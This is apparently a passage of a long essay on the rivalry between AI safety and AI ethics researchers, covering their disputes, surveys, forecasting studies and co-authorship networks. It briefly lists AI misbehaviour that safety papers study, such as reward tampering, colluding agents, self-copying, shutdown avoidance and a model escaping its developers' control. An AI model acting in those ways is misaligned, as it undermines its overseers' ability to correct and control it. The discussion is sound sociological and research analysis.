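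*Examining Popular Arguments* considers a more general version, which holds that AI can cause a catastrophe only if people are careless, greedy or badly regulated. Society should therefore work on those failings, which it has reason to do anyway, and needn't spend much on AI takeover scenarios. The paper agrees that many serious risks have such causes, but it gives a hypothetical case in which research groups each act sensibly and publish results that are dangerous in combination. A defender can call that a human failing too, but then every technological accident is one, and the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to do. Finding out which failings matter most may also require studying the takeover scenarios. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the conclusion, though the objection can be judged separately from that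 affiliation.

The disagreement about present and future people has changed as forecasters have come to expect advanced AI sooner. When it seemed many decades away, concern about it depended partly on how much one cared about people not yet born. If it could arrive within ten years, most of its victims would be people alive today, and Häggström proposes dropping the labels "near-term" and "long-term". Whittaker's objection still applies, because it is about whose danger counts. In an interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she argued that waiting for a threat to everyone implies that threats to marginalised people "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person in the world".

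Some objections to the safety community's values do not depend on forecasts. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said her main interest in writing about TESCREAL with Émile Torres was "the eugenics angle" of the movement to build AI with general, human-like abilities. She objects to people's reasons for building it and to what they hope it will do, so she would presumably still object if they built it safely.

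Dan Hendrycks, a prominent safety researcher, now makes a related complaint. He directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximise total happiness, imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. A disagreement about values predicts this attack, whereas loyalty to one's own community would not.

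The last dispute is whether AI companies can be partners. Much safety research takes place inside them, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected papers from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers there can study the newest models first, but they depend on employers who profit from releasing them. Gebru sees the companies' warnings as a way to escape existing law.

Safety researchers disagree among themselves about whether to work with AI companies. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and announced that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Both men think the danger is grave, but only Coxon left the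 company, so someone's estimate of the risk doesn't determine whether they will work with AI companies.

### What 3,550 papers are about

If these disagreements matter to research, they should affect what each community publishes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for differences between the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and those of 1,780 safety papers.

They first used software to find words and topics typical of each collection. They used the results to draw up lists of specific risks, which they revised over three rounds, ending with 60 for ethics and 56 for safety. They made similar lists of remedies. One of the two researchers then went through all the papers in random order and gave each up to three labels. This researcher labelled every paper twice, once from its own field's list and once from both lists combined. The first set of labels shows what each field works on. The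 second shows where the fields overlap, because an ethics paper could receive a label from the safety list and vice versa.

Ethics papers were mostly about discrimination and exclusion, especially bias in automated decisions. The most common subject in safety papers was badly specified systems rather than extinction. This covers poor modelling choices, models that fit their training data too closely, and flawed tests of what a model can do. Much of AI safety is ordinary engineering, which would probably surprise anyone who knows the field only from newspapers.

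Some risks appeared only, or almost only, in one collection. Among those in the ethics papers were:

- software that manages people at work
- decisions that people have no way to challenge
- data collection without consent
- the unequal effects of environmental damage
- conflicts between different groups' values
- gaps between how fair a system is and how fair it seems

Among those in the safety papers were:

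- AI agents that improve themselves or collude with each other
- tampering with the reward signals that train an agent
- agents that try dangerous actions while learning
- mesa-optimisation, in which a trained model develops goals of its own
- models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer

The methods differed as well. Safety researchers almost never involved the people a system affects, and none of the ethics papers covered monitoring models' written reasoning.

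Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven kinds of risk that both fields study, usually for different reasons:

| Shared risk | What ethics papers ask | What safety papers ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Systems nobody can explain** | Can people understand a decision and act on it? | What happens inside the model, and can we monitor and control it? |
| **Poorly specified systems** | Where do people and AI misunderstand each other, and what biases emerge in use? | Do we know how the system works and how it should work? |
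| **Unreliable tests and results** | Do tests measure fairness? | Do tests measure robustness and dangerous abilities? |
| **Weak governance** | Who is liable? | Is the system reliable throughout its life? |
| **Undisclosed training data** | Where did the data come from, and was its use legal? | How do the data affect what a model can do and what it memorises? |
| **Conditions that change after training** | Does the system stay fair? | Does it keep working? |
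| **Malicious use** | Can people use AI for impersonation or give it unethical commands? | Can attackers get past a model's safeguards or corrupt its training data? |

The first row fits the dispute over systems and institutions particularly well. Ethics researchers want explanations so that people can hold someone to account after a failure, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure. But these purposes don't conflict, and Piper's example of climate scientists shows that people can study different problems without becoming enemies.

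The papers contain little direct argument about extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments* notes that critics of existential risk have mostly made their case in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and that few scholarly papers set it out rigorously. Most of the dispute therefore takes place outside the literature that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured.

### Are the papers becoming more alike?

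Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also tested whether the two literatures are converging. A language model turned each title and abstract into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The researchers treated each list as an arrow and compared arrows by their cosine similarity:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two arrows and θ is the angle between them. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average similarity between ethics and safety papers rose over the years. The researchers also compared each field's papers from each year with the other field's overall average, and found that safety papers were moving towards ethics more than ethics papers were moving towards safety.

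That measures subject and wording, not opinion, so two abstracts that draw opposite conclusions about the same chatbot would score as very similar. A likely reason for the trend is that both communities now study language models. This was a bigger change for safety researchers, because much of their earlier work was about agents learning by trial and error in simulated worlds, while ethics researchers were already studying products that people used.

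Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have inflated the recent similarity scores by making everyone's prose sound the same. If so, the scores could rise with no change in what researchers work on. The warning applies less to the finding that safety papers moved more than ethics papers, because a general change in style doesn't obviously explain that difference.

One person assigned the labels behind the list of shared risks, so there is no way to tell how often another reader would have chosen different ones. This matters most for overlaps, where the annotator has to decide, for example, whether an ethics paper about unhelpful explanations also belongs under the safety label for models nobody can interpret. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the communities to work together on shared problems, so generous labelling would suit their argument. But they have published all the labels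 for others to check, and they left out "sociotechnical safety", a newer body of work that brings social science into AI safety and would probably have increased the overlap.

### Why experts disagree about extinction

Well-informed people give very different odds of catastrophe, and counting topics cannot explain why. In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute arranged for people who disagreed about the odds to spend eight weeks trying to find the reasons. It published *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* in March 2024. Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical. The worried participants were experts recommended by people in effective altruism, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in prediction contests, and the other two were experts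 in the field. The sceptics were not chosen to represent AI ethics, so the study is about one of the five disagreements and not the rivalry as a whole.

The participants read background material, debated online and made forecasts. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31. Their median forecasts hardly converged:

| | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
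| **Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start** | 0.10% | 25% |
| **The same, at the end** | 0.12% | 20% |
| **AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100** | 90% | 88% |
| **Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future** | 2450 | 2045 |
| **Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years** | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics and the worried participants disagree about what will happen after powerful AI arrives, and above all about how fast. They do not disagree about whether it is coming this century, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts,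 but three of them attributed this to the attention AI had begun to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4.

The groups also looked for cruxes, questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration like this would shift their views. Even so, the institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points only to 21.5.

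These results support the idea that people can disagree deeply and sincerely about the risk, but give less support to the idea that such disagreement produces hostility. The two groups' final estimates differed by a factor of more than 160, yet they worked together for two months. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. The participants had volunteered and moderators kept the discussion going, so the setting was gentler than social media. The results still suggest that something besides the size of the disagreement made ethics and safety researchers so angry with each other.

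Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed a broader group. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Of 1,090 people invited, 111 answered. About two thirds were academics, mostly in machine learning, and 9% were safety researchers. Ethics researchers had no separate category. Respondents' opinions clustered around two views of AI, as a tool that people can control and as an agent that they may be unable to control.

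The clusters are looser than their labels suggest. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, assuming everyone answered both. One respondent thought the most pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", a view that would fit in at FAccT.

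Field found that respondents who knew the safety community's concepts were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. Field infers that much scepticism may come from not knowing the research.

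There are reasons to doubt that people dismiss AI risk mainly because they don't know the arguments. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, and they would be both well read and worried, which could produce part of the correlation. Field also gave everyone a short text to read, and those who read arguments about AI risk barely changed their minds. If ignorance were the main obstacle, those arguments should have had more effect, even though a few pages can't replace a literature.

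### Who has changed their mind since 2023

AI has become far more capable since GPT-4, and companies now report that their models have misbehaved in serious ways. If the rivalry were mainly about facts, these developments should have changed some people's positions.

Gebru's position has not changed. In January 2024 she appeared on a podcast that The Nation's *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems* (2024) presents as a review of the past year's hype. In October 2026, soon after winning a Right Livelihood Award for her work on AI's harms, she told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that companies were selling "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. She said the result was "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of its own regulation. A month later, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026) introduced her as a critic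 of tech leaders' "cult-like behavior" and of the environmental damage from data centres.

Emily Bender, who wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper with Gebru, has also held her position. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat both the "boosters" who promise a wonderful future and the "doomers" who fear extinction as sources of hype.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, defended Coxon against personal attacks in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepted that AI poses many real risks and thought some of Coxon's claims were true, but he considered others speculative and rejected the idea that humanity might be gone by 2030.

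Others have moved towards the safety community's view. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't simply notice a murderous AI and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning that AI was an existential risk, though he had malicious people in mind more than a superintelligence. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. That is remarkable for people whose careers depend on AI, but the survey does not show how many had changed their minds or how many work on ethics.

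A few famous critics are a poor guide to the ethics community. People who have defended a position in public for years have the most to lose by giving it up, and a doctoral student who became more worried about loss of control would not make the news. In a sign that views may be shifting, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers covered malicious use more from 2024, including cyberattacks and ways around models' safeguards. But someone can study those problems and still dismiss the risk of extinction.

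### Why standing still proves little

More capable AI is evidence about only some of the disagreements. Gebru's description of the systems as faulty is now harder to defend as a general claim, although a powerful system can still be unreliable. More capable AI doesn't weaken her argument that the builders are responsible. Her argument about regulation arguably gained support two days before the October interview, when President Trump and leading AI executives signed safety standards that were entirely voluntary. Someone who cares mainly about the power of AI companies could follow the news closely for three years and reasonably end up more convinced.

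Even on the question of extinction, people who respond correctly to the same evidence can move further apart. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on the odds of a belief:

odds afterwards = odds before × (how likely the evidence is if the belief is true ÷ how likely it is if the belief is false)

Suppose a model escapes its developers' control, an event five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't (an invented figure). A sceptic who starts with a 0.12% probability of catastrophe, like those in the forecasting study, should rise to 0.6%. A worried person who starts at 20% should rise to 56%. Both have moved in the right direction, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 55. Bringing the sceptic up to 20% would take evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't.

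Group identity can affect the calculation through trust. Reports of dangerous AI behaviour often come from the companies that build the systems. A reader who believes these companies exaggerate AI's powers to impress investors will expect such reports whether or not the danger is real, so the ratio is close to one and the reader's opinion barely changes. A safety researcher with friends at Anthropic may believe the same report. Both sensibly consider the source, but each probably learned whom to trust from colleagues.

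In the forecasting study, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the most likely reason is that a change of mind among people one respects would signal surprising new information. Another possible reason is that people prefer to agree with their friends.

Beliefs can also determine which group people join. A student who finds the arguments about superintelligence convincing may apply for a safety fellowship, while one who is angry about biased policing software may submit a paper to FAccT. Ten years later, their beliefs will closely match those of their communities, even if neither community has influenced them. A survey taken then would show the same pattern if they had joined by chance and adopted their colleagues' opinions.

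Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by surveying students before they choose a field and again several years later. If the future ethics and safety researchers already disagree in the first survey, they held their beliefs before they joined. If they agree at first and disagree later, the communities probably changed their views, though part of that change might simply come from what they learned there.

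## The co-authorship network and the researchers who bridge it

Co-authorship shows how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together, and which researchers have worked in both communities. Research papers already record this, whereas following students through their careers would take years. Co-authorship does not reveal what people think of each other.

### Gaps and brokers

Sociologists draw such records as a network, with a dot for each person and a line, or tie, between people who have worked together. Ties usually form clusters because people tend to meet new colleagues through old ones. When two clusters have few or no direct ties between them, Ronald Burt calls the gap a structural hole. *Reassessing Constraint’s Meaning* quotes his 1992 definition, a "separation between nonredundant contacts". Two contacts are redundant if they know each other well, since they will probably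 pass on the same news.

A broker is someone whose ties cross such a gap. Kwon (2020), in *Network Brokerage*, traces the idea to Georg Simmel's writing on how a third person affects a pair and to Mark Granovetter's 1973 article on weak ties, although neither used the word. One common way to find brokers is to measure betweenness, which Linton Freeman proposed in 1977. A researcher has high betweenness if they are in the middle of many of the shortest co-author chains that link pairs of other people.

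Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo work on AI safety and have all written papers with one another. Dev, Eve and Finn have done the same in AI ethics. The only tie between the groups is a paper by Cleo and Dev. The network's homophily, the share of ties that join people in the same group, is therefore six out of seven, or 86%.

To know whether 86% is high, we need the chance level. Six people make 15 pairs, and six of those pairs are within a group. If someone dealt out the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, a tie would join people with the same label 6/15 of the time, or 40%. (With two large groups of equal size, the chance level is close to 50%.)

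If Cleo leaves the field, four ties remain, homophily rises to 100%, and no chain of co-authors connects the two sides. One extra paper by Ana and Eve would have kept them connected.

Cleo's importance comes from the shape of the network as well as the division between safety and ethics. The other five people make ten pairs, and Cleo links six of them whatever their labels are. If we shuffled the labels, Cleo would still be on an average of 60% of the paths between other people with different labels. With the real labels, the figure is 100%, and the division accounts for the 40-point difference.

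### Five kinds of broker

In 1989 Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez distinguished five roles, according to which groups the broker and the two other people belong to. LibreTexts' *Brokerage* explains them with diagrams. In AI they might look like this:

| Role | Whom the broker links | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Coordinator** | Two members of the broker's own group | A safety researcher introduces two safety researchers |
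| **Itinerant broker, or consultant** | Two members of a group the broker is not in | An ethics researcher introduces two safety researchers |
| **Gatekeeper** | An outsider to the broker's own group | A safety researcher brings an ethics method into safety work |
| **Representative** | The broker's own group to an outsider | An ethics researcher presents ethics findings to safety researchers |
| **Liaison** | Members of two groups, neither of them the broker's own | A statistician sets up a project for both communities |

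The William T. Grant Foundation suggests that gatekeepers filter information well because they speak the same language as the people who receive it, while liaisons may be better at combining what two groups know.

Co-authorship ties have no direction, so gatekeepers and representatives are indistinguishable in a co-authorship network. LibreTexts also warns against overinterpreting these roles, because dividing any network into groups produces "brokers", even when the division is random.

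### What Roytburg and Miller counted

In December 2025 Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller published a large study of the co-authorship network, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI or machine learning in general and five cover language processing. The others are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They searched these papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, which left 11,831. A language model then discarded papers whose main topic was neither field, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

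Roytburg and Miller labelled papers that matched only safety terms as pure safety, those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the 9.5% that matched both as mixed. They labelled authors the same way, using all of each author's papers, and kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers for the network.

Homophily among these authors was 83.1%. The top 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities. Of the cross-community pairs, 16.9% could reach each other in five steps or fewer, compared with the 21.5% expected with random labels. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 authors with the most ties, homophily rose to 90.7%. They concluded that contact between the communities depends on a few people and would be easy to break.

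According to the study's abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging, but the results give that figure (88.1%) for the top 5% of authors. The blogger bradleclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, repeats the claim about papers and misreads the results as showing that connectivity between the communities falls to zero without the top 1% of bridge authors. After Roytburg and Miller removed 100 authors, the top 1% were on none of the paths between the communities, but the same happened in both of the randomised networks they used for comparison. The 100 probably included everyone in the original top 1%, who could then no longer be on any path. The top 5% were still on 81.8% of the paths, so many paths must have survived.

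### How much of the gap comes from the groups

The two randomised networks also show how much of the concentration has to do with safety and ethics. In one, Roytburg and Miller kept all the ties and shuffled the labels, as in the example with Cleo. In the other, they kept each author's number of ties but chose their co-authors at random.

| Share of cross-community paths | Real network | Shuffled labels | Shuffled ties |
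|---|---|---|---|
| **Through the top 1% of authors** | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| **Through the top 5% of authors** | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

When the community labels are shuffled, the top 1% of researchers are still on 52.9% of the paths. The division between the communities therefore adds only about five percentage points, and the other 53 arise because a few prolific people have far more co-authors than everyone else. If those people left, researchers would also lose connections to many members of their own community.

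The homophily result is stronger. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of ties involving a safety researcher are with another safety researcher, and that the equivalent figure for ethics is 68.2%. These figures imply that about 51% of all ties would be within one field by chance, well below the observed 83.1%. But the percentages are consistent only if every author in the network is assigned to one field, even though 51% of those authors are mixed. Many of the ties that Roytburg and Miller describe as between people "exclusively focused" on one field must therefore join people who only lean towards that field.

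The method also creates some homophily by itself, because the labels come from the same papers as the ties. Suppose two people have written three papers each, including one together, and a coin toss decided whether each paper was about safety or ethics. Each author gets the label of the majority of their papers. If the joint paper is about safety, each author has a 3/4 chance of ending up on the safety side, so the chance that their labels match is

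(3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5%

Homophily is well above 50% even though neither researcher prefers their own side. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it breaks the link between people's labels and their joint papers. It would be better to label people by something that came before their collaboration, such as the subject of their doctorate.

The results on distance are weaker still:

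| Pairs who can reach each other within | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 steps** | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| **5 steps** | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| **7 steps** | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five and seven co-authorship steps, ethics researchers are harder to reach from within their own field than from AI safety. This suggests that the ethics network is scattered rather than cut off from AI safety.

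The expected figure of 21.5% is also odd. Shuffling labels doesn't change how many pairs can reach each other, so this figure should be an average of the three rates in the five-step row. For groups of the sizes Roytburg and Miller give, that is about 18.5%. The expected figure may be higher because the shuffle also gave safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who probably have more papers and more ties. If so, the division explains a gap of about two points rather than five.

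The search terms also affect who is in the network. The safety terms include "testing" and "validation", which appear in all kinds of machine learning papers, and the ethics terms include "hate speech" and "copyright". In a trial, the false-positive rate was 41% for the safety terms and 56% for the ethics terms. The language model removed most of the irrelevant papers, and its decisions closely matched those of two human annotators, but the keywords still determined which side a paper was on.

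FAccT and AIES supplied 1,349 of the papers, so more than half of the 2,959 pure ethics papers must have come from other conferences. Their authors may be language researchers who once built a hate speech filter and don't know about the rivalry. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because they haven't been reviewed and many later appear at conferences. This is reasonable for a study of academic research, but it excludes much of the AI safety community's newest work. Someone who writes for both LessWrong and FAccT could be an important broker but look like an ordinary ethics researcher in this network.

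### Are the barriers more social than intellectual?

Roytburg and Miller argue that because the gap persists despite overlapping topics, the barriers are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual". Their data can't settle this, because papers on the same topic can address quite different questions, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's comparison showed. People also choose co-authors for their skills. A researcher who wants to stop an agent from tampering with its rewards needs someone who can train agents, and has little need for an expert on interviewing benefit claimants, even if the two get along.

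To judge whether 83% is unusual, we need to know how much other neighbouring specialties mix. Bradleclerc cites a 2020 study of Brazilian science by Lopes and colleagues, in which 35.2% of collaborations crossed disciplinary boundaries, but admits that the comparison isn't direct. A better benchmark would be two specialties at the same conferences with no history of hostility, such as privacy and robustness. If their homophily were also about 80%, ordinary specialisation could explain the safety–ethics figure.

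A more direct test would compare pairs of authors whose papers are equally similar in content. If pairs from opposite communities still wrote together less often than pairs from the same one, topic could not fully explain the gap. Roytburg and Miller have already mapped the papers by similarity of meaning, so they have much of the data for such a test. Practical obstacles, such as working in different cities, could still explain part of the remaining gap.

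### What brokers gain

*Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (Burt, 2004) studied 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company. A survey asked whom they discussed their work with and what one change they would make to improve the supply chain. Two senior managers then rated the resulting 455 ideas from 1 to 5 without seeing who had proposed them.

Managers whose contacts mostly did not know each other had better ideas. Judges rated their ideas 2.4 on average, compared with 1.5 for those of managers with closed circles of contacts, and dismissed 14% of them, compared with 43%. Managers with the more open networks also got better performance reviews, more promotions and, in the senior ranks, higher pay. Burt argues that brokers are in "an import-export business", because an idea that everyone in one group knows may be new and useful in another. For example, an ethics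 researcher who learns how safety researchers trace a model's internal workings could use the technique to find out why a hiring model rejects certain applicants.

Burt found an association between brokerage and good ideas, but brokerage may not cause them, since people with good ideas may attract a wider range of contacts. The company Burt studied also had leaders who wanted its divisions to work together and could reward people for helping. Nobody is in charge of both AI communities, and a technique that an ethics researcher borrows from safety research might impress neither.

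Even the company's many successful brokers did little to close the gaps. Most managers discussed their ideas with close colleagues. Ten months after the survey, Burt asked the new head of the supply chain about 100 of the most promising ideas, and only 16 of the managers behind them seemed to have tried to win support. In AI, too, a few people could build good careers on knowing both communities without bringing them closer together.

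### What brokers lose

Working across fields takes time. Leahey and colleagues studied 854 scientists at American research centres with links to industry (Leahey, 2017, *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*). They measured how interdisciplinary a paper was by the range of fields it cited, giving more weight to fields that were far apart. Scientists at the 80th percentile for interdisciplinarity had published 24 articles, compared with 26 for those at the 20th, but had 297 citations instead of 253. The more interdisciplinary scientists also had more hits and more flops.

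The main obstacle was doing the research. Collaborators from distant fields found it harder to communicate, although the survey evidence came from only 68 papers. Teams that had worked together before lost less output. Leahey and colleagues found no sign that journals took longer to review interdisciplinary papers. Scientists who wrote for several fields but kept each paper to one field published more than others.

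For AI researchers, this suggests that a joint project on safety and ethics would take some extra time, but perhaps not much, since both fields now study language models. In the study, drawing on several closely related fields didn't reduce scientists' output. But those scientists weren't crossing between hostile communities, so the study can't show how much time hostility would add. *Interdisciplinarity dilemma* notes that the wider evidence on citations, output and funding is mixed, and that funders encourage interdisciplinary work while universities still evaluate people by discipline.

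In 1999, David Krackhardt pointed out that a broker who is a full member of two groups loses the freedom to move between them that Burt's broker has. He studied Simmelian ties, which are close mutual ties between two people who both have close mutual ties to at least one of the same other people. Groups connected by these ties can enforce their norms because members talk to each other about anyone who breaks them. A person who belongs to two such groups has to follow both sets of norms, and so has less freedom than a member of one.

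A researcher might have close friends at FAccT who think nobody should take money from AI companies, and close friends in AI safety who work at Anthropic. Accepting a grant from Anthropic could offend the first group, and denouncing the grant could offend the second. In an interview for Faculti's *When brokerage between friendship cliques endangers trust* (2021), Martin Kilduff discusses a similar problem in workplaces, where friends expect openness and favours but the organisation expects discretion and neutrality. He argues that people keep others' trust more easily if their personality suits the role. A co-authorship network doesn't show who faces this problem, because it records papers by close friends and papers by near-strangers in the same way.

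Researchers who bridge the two fields may also struggle to get funding. Bradleclerc imagines someone who wants to use interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, to find out how language models encode racial bias. Safety funders might consider the topic too far from their priorities, and ethics funders might not be able to judge the method. This is plausible, but bradleclerc exaggerates in adding that a researcher who tries to satisfy both kinds of funder "basically doesn't exist". Roytburg and Miller found 609 mixed papers, and although their keywords are crude, somebody must have funded the real collaborations among them.

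### Four researchers who work across the gap

Inioluwa Deborah Raji comes from AI ethics and worked with Joy Buolamwini to test whether companies had fixed racial and gender bias in their face-analysis software. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, by Raji and Roel Dobbe, uses real failures to argue that safety research should also examine the people and organisations around an AI system. This makes Raji a representative, who takes the methods of AI ethics to safety researchers. Raji's expertise has brought access to powerful people, including a place at a closed Senate forum with technology executives in September 2023. Raji has engaged with safety researchers without adopting their priorities, and wrote in *The Atlantic* after the forum that AI's present matters more than its imagined future.

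Seth Lazar, who helped to run FAccT in 2022, is also a representative. When the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan replied that the people who control AI were a more pressing danger than AI itself. That summer, Lazar and Alondra Nelson published an article on whose terms should define AI safety. Lazar has gained influence over the terms of the debate, since people who try to define AI safety, such as Fearnley and Habli, now quote the article.

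Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning, started out in neither community. He helped with the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI, before joining the safety side in 2023. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose January 2025 edition lists both Raji and Nelson among its contributors. In that role he is a gatekeeper who brings ethics researchers into a safety project. Roytburg and Miller complain that the report largely neglects bias, though it has a section on the subject. Their network leaves out the report because it isn't a conference paper. In May 2023 Bengio told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work. That feeling came from doubting his earlier research and had little to do with working alongside ethicists.

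Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, doesn't fit any of the five roles. Kasirzadeh has published at FAccT and also writes about existential risk. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh argues that AI could cause a catastrophe gradually, as disinformation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken society until it can't recover from a further shock. If that is right, some research on present harms is also research on existential risk. This argument combines beliefs from both groups into something new. Burt calls this kind of brokerage synthesis and ranks it above making each group aware of the other's concerns.

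Gould and Fernandez put each person in one group, so their scheme can't describe someone who belongs to two. Balázs Vedres and David Stark (2010) call that person's position a structural fold. They found that Hungarian business groups with overlapping members performed better but were also more likely to break up.

People on the safety side have acted as representatives too, including Matthijs Maas, who was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2021. Stix and Maas (2021) argued that researchers on near-term and long-term problems disagree about less than they think, and that similar collaboration had helped earlier expert communities influence policy.

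These examples don't show that crossing over is usually safe, because they are all well-known researchers. A doctoral student who tried to join both communities and got a job in neither would be much harder to find. Leahey and colleagues found that scientists at the most and least prestigious universities did more interdisciplinary work than those in the middle. One explanation is that people in the middle have a position to lose but not enough prestige to protect it.

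### What the four explanations predict for them

If boundary work causes the rivalry, representatives should have a harder time than gatekeepers. Raji, a representative, asks safety researchers to accept outside expertise, which threatens their authority to define their own field. Bengio, a gatekeeper, decides how much ethics expertise to include in a safety report, so he can keep that authority while appearing open.

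If AI safety and AI ethics are competing for status, the Matthew effect should give most of the rewards of working across the two fields to people who are already famous. Established brokers would also have a reason to keep the communities apart, because their knowledge of both sides is less valuable once everyone has it.

Social identity theory suggests that much of the criticism of researchers who bridge the two fields will come from their own field. The black sheep effect implies that an ethics researcher who joins a safety project will face more anger from people at FAccT than from safety researchers, even if people at FAccT accept the project's conclusions.

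According to the substantive disagreement account, a broker's conclusions matter more than who they work with. Ethics researchers should not object to Lazar talking to safety researchers, because he still thinks concentrated power is the greater danger. They should object to someone who comes to believe extinction is likely, even if that person never works with anyone new.

Raji's and Lazar's careers are consistent with this last prediction, but they don't rule out group loyalty. Both kept the priorities of AI ethics, so their colleagues had little reason to see them as defectors. A more useful test would compare ethics researchers who started working with safety researchers without changing their views to those who changed their views but kept the same collaborators. Roytburg and Miller's mixed authors would be a good place to look for the first group. Loyalty would be the likelier cause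 if the first group began to get fewer invitations and citations from AI ethics, and disagreement would be if only the second group did.

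## Shared goals, contact and attempts at reconciliation

Few researchers work in both AI safety and AI ethics, so a lasting reconciliation would have to include the many who work in only one. Psychologists have studied two ways of improving relations between groups: giving them a goal that neither can reach alone, and getting their members to meet. The experiments involved schoolboys, soldiers and cricketers, but they suggest what to expect from AI researchers' attempts at reconciliation since 2018.

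### The Rattlers and the Eagles

According to realistic conflict theory, groups become hostile when they compete for real, scarce resources. Their members come to dislike each other if only one group can win, and become friendlier if each group needs the other's help. The best-known evidence comes from a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma, which Sherif, Harvey and colleagues ran as an experiment without telling the campers and described in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (1954).

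The 22 boys were 11 or 12 years old, white, Protestant and middle-class, and did reasonably well at school. None of them knew each other. The researchers chose similar boys so that differences in background could not explain a later quarrel. They posed as camp staff and took notes out of the boys' sight.

In the first stage, two groups camped separately, formed friendships within their own group and named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. In the second, they competed in a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and other contests, where only the winners received a prize, which was pocket knives. They traded insults, raided each other's cabins and burned each other's flags.

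In the third stage, the researchers tried to make peace between the groups. They started with simple contact, bringing the groups together seven times for meals, films and fireworks, but it did not help. Some Rattlers dropped their pencils when they noticed the brand was "Eagle", and one lunch ended with the two sides throwing mashed potatoes.

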